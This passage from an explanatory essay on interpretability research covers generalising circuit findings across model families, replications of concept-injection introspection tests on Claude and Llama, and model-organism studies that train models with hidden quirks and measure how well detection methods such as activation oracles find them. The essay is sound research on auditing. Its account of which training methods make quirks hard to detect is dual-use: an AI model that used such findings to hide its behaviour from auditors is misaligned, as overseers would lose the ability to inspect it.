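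Llama 3.2 1B, from a third model family, also uses grouped-query attention, yet Choe and colleagues found that it recalls facts mainly through early feed-forward layers. Grouped-query attention alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model rely on early attention. Venkatesh says researchers would need to train matched models with and without it to isolate its effect.

Comparing two model families can reveal a difference but leaves dozens of possible causes for it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, covers more families. It applies one search method with the same settings to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. Each model does the Mary-and-John task and a year-completion task, with three samples of prompts and with random circuits for comparison. One search takes between 86 and 366 seconds, so all 36 would take less than four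 hours. Running time is therefore a weak reason to test only one family when the searches are automated and the models are small.

### Introspection in Claude and Llama

Sometimes the first result comes from a closed model that outsiders can't examine. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Lindsey concluded that "modern language models possess at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness", which is a claim about many more models than these.

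A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on the largest open Llama model. To succeed, a model had to report an injection, name the concept, do so before its own text could reveal the concept, and stay coherent. According to the post, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, while Llama succeeded in none of 400. With weak injections, Llama wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept, and with strong ones it named the concept in otherwise incoherent text.

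If the success rate was 20% for every concept, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because all 20 trials in a single setting would fail only about 1% of the time. But the replication used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps". A model might detect some concepts often and others never, so testing two concepts has the same weakness as testing two templates. The author also notes that the Llama weights were compressed to 8 bits and that Anthropic's injection code may differ from the replication's.

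The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The null result supports the narrower claim that not all large post-trained models pass this strict test under these conditions. It can't show that post-training is the cause, because Claude and Llama also differ in data, architecture and probably size.

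A commenter replied with a different explanation from the post *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeats concept injection with 50 concepts on 14 open models from five families. Its author checks whether an injection also makes "yes" a more likely answer to unrelated factual questions, the same kind of control as asking whether Ana and Ben are on *different* teams. The author attributes the shifts to how confident the model already was in "yes" or "no" on each prompt, and argues that open models don't meet the requirements for introspection.

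The Llama post's author liked this explanation but replied that the 14 models didn't include Claude, so the result couldn't settle what Anthropic's training does, and that only someone at Anthropic could run the decisive test. The commenter agreed but pointed out that large open models have roughly the same false positive rate as Opus 4.1. Both are right, since results from five model families make it more plausible that something simpler than introspection explains the Claude result, but can't show that it does.

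Replications also use different measures. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes one on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that measured the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" and found that this difference depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. A small shift in logits can count as a success by that measure and as a failure under Lindsey's criteria. Saying that a result replicates in Qwen but not in Llama would therefore compare two tests as much as two model families.

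### Many models, one way of making them

Some studies test interpretability methods on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have trained to have an unusual behaviour. If a method finds that behaviour, it might also find behaviours that nobody intended.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms finetuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's on the first few tokens of random web text. They then gave an AI agent the words associated with this difference and examples of text produced by steering with it. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

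The 33 organisms covered three model families and a wide range of sizes, but researchers had made them all by narrow fine-tuning, which means further training on data about one subject or behaviour. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data also greatly weakened the traces that narrow fine-tuning left. The shared training method limited what the study could show about models trained in other ways, and adding more families would not have removed that limit.

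In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied the training method. They used seven methods to teach three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, to two models with about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. This produced 61 model organisms. They also adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk expressed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

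They then made 96 more organisms by *distillation*, training a fresh model on text written by a model that already had the quirk. One of their detection methods, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained organisms and 16.3% for those distilled from them. Organisms that got their quirk from altered data in the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one, were also among the hardest to interpret.

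The ranking of the seven methods changed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and changed it little in four. This conflicts with the consistent reduction that Minder and colleagues found. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on a quirk that was hard to detect under most methods, which left little room for variation.

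These are small models with harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large one. The study does show that researchers need to test across the range of cases their claim covers. To claim that a method finds hidden behaviours, they need to test it on model organisms made in several ways, and to claim that language models compare teams at a certain depth, they need to test several model families.

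### The case for studying one model

Wang and colleagues found the Mary-and-John circuit by studying GPT-2 small in detail. Tigges and colleagues then knew which types of attention head to look for in Pythia because Wang and colleagues had described them. Six quick searches in six models would probably not have revealed what each type of head does. Studying more models also can't fix a weak explanation of the first, as the dispute over group multiplication in toy networks shows.

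Time and computing limit how many models a study can examine in depth. An automated search may take minutes, but working out what each head contributes takes much longer, and even Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of their circuit searches because of the computing required. Closed weights are a stricter limit, since researchers at one company usually can't patch a competitor's model, and academics can't patch either company's.

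Some questions also concern only one model. An auditor checking whether a deployed system hides a behaviour learns little from whether other systems hide it. Trott quotes an argument by Olah and colleagues (2020) that if circuits are not universal, researchers may have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance". He accepts that generalisation doesn't matter for research that aims only to describe one case, but he thinks most interpretability research aims for more.

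An existence claim doesn't need evidence from a second model family, but a reviewer can fairly ask for it if the paper's title or abstract refers to "language models" in general.

### What another family can and can't settle

Suppose a share q of all model families has a mechanism, and researchers test n families picked at random. The chance of finding it in all of them is qⁿ. If they do find it in all of them, they can rule out, at the usual 5% level, any share below

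0.05^(1/n).

This lower bound is 5% for one family, 22% for two and 61% for six. A second success raises it considerably, but even six successes out of six are compatible with more than a third of families lacking the mechanism. The calculation is also optimistic, because researchers use the models that companies and laboratories release, which Trott points out aren't a representative sample.

One valid counterexample refutes a claim about all language models, but a replication can fail for reasons that don't count against the claim. The second model may do the task badly, its tokenizer may split the names differently so that the prompts no longer line up, or the intervention may be too weak. Researchers should check that the model gives the right answers and run a positive control before they conclude that the mechanism is missing.

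The researchers also have to find the matching components in the second model. In the invented study, if the first model has 12 layers and the second has 28, layer 8 corresponds by relative depth to about layer 19. Trott's results suggest starting the search there. Because matching function matters more than matching depth, the researchers would then train a new probe at each layer, look for heads whose output depends on whether the teams match, and patch those heads to see if the answer changes.

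*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) automates the matching. It takes importance scores for the components of one model and uses a learned matrix to convert them into scores for the other model's components. Training adjusts the matrix until the selected components are faithful, and a penalty keeps the matrix sparse. This avoids a full circuit search in the second model. But a flexible matrix might yield a faithful circuit whatever scores it starts from, much as a flexible probe can learn arbitrary labels. Shuffling the first model's scores and retraining the matrix would show how much the first circuit contributed.

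### From small open models to frontier systems

Most direct circuit searches use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, according to the same paper. Llama 3.1 405B is about 50 times that size, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude. Tigges and colleagues found a stable algorithm over an 18-fold range of sizes, but only within one family and on a task that the smallest model could already do. Extending that result to a frontier system means changing the size, family and training method at once, and usually the difficulty of the task too.

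Venkatesh summarises work by Lieberum and colleagues (2023) on a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Standard circuit methods still located the important components but gave only a partial understanding of what those components did. Szablewski and colleagues add that many frontier models have no natural counterpart for comparison. This is a practical obstacle because the methods they tested generally worked best when they could compare a model organism with the model it came from.

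Studies of small open models can show that a mechanism is possible and provide a specific prediction about larger ones. Usually only the developer of Claude or another closed model can check whether it has the mechanism. Outside researchers can make that check easier by publishing their prompts, the intervention and the result that would count against their prediction.
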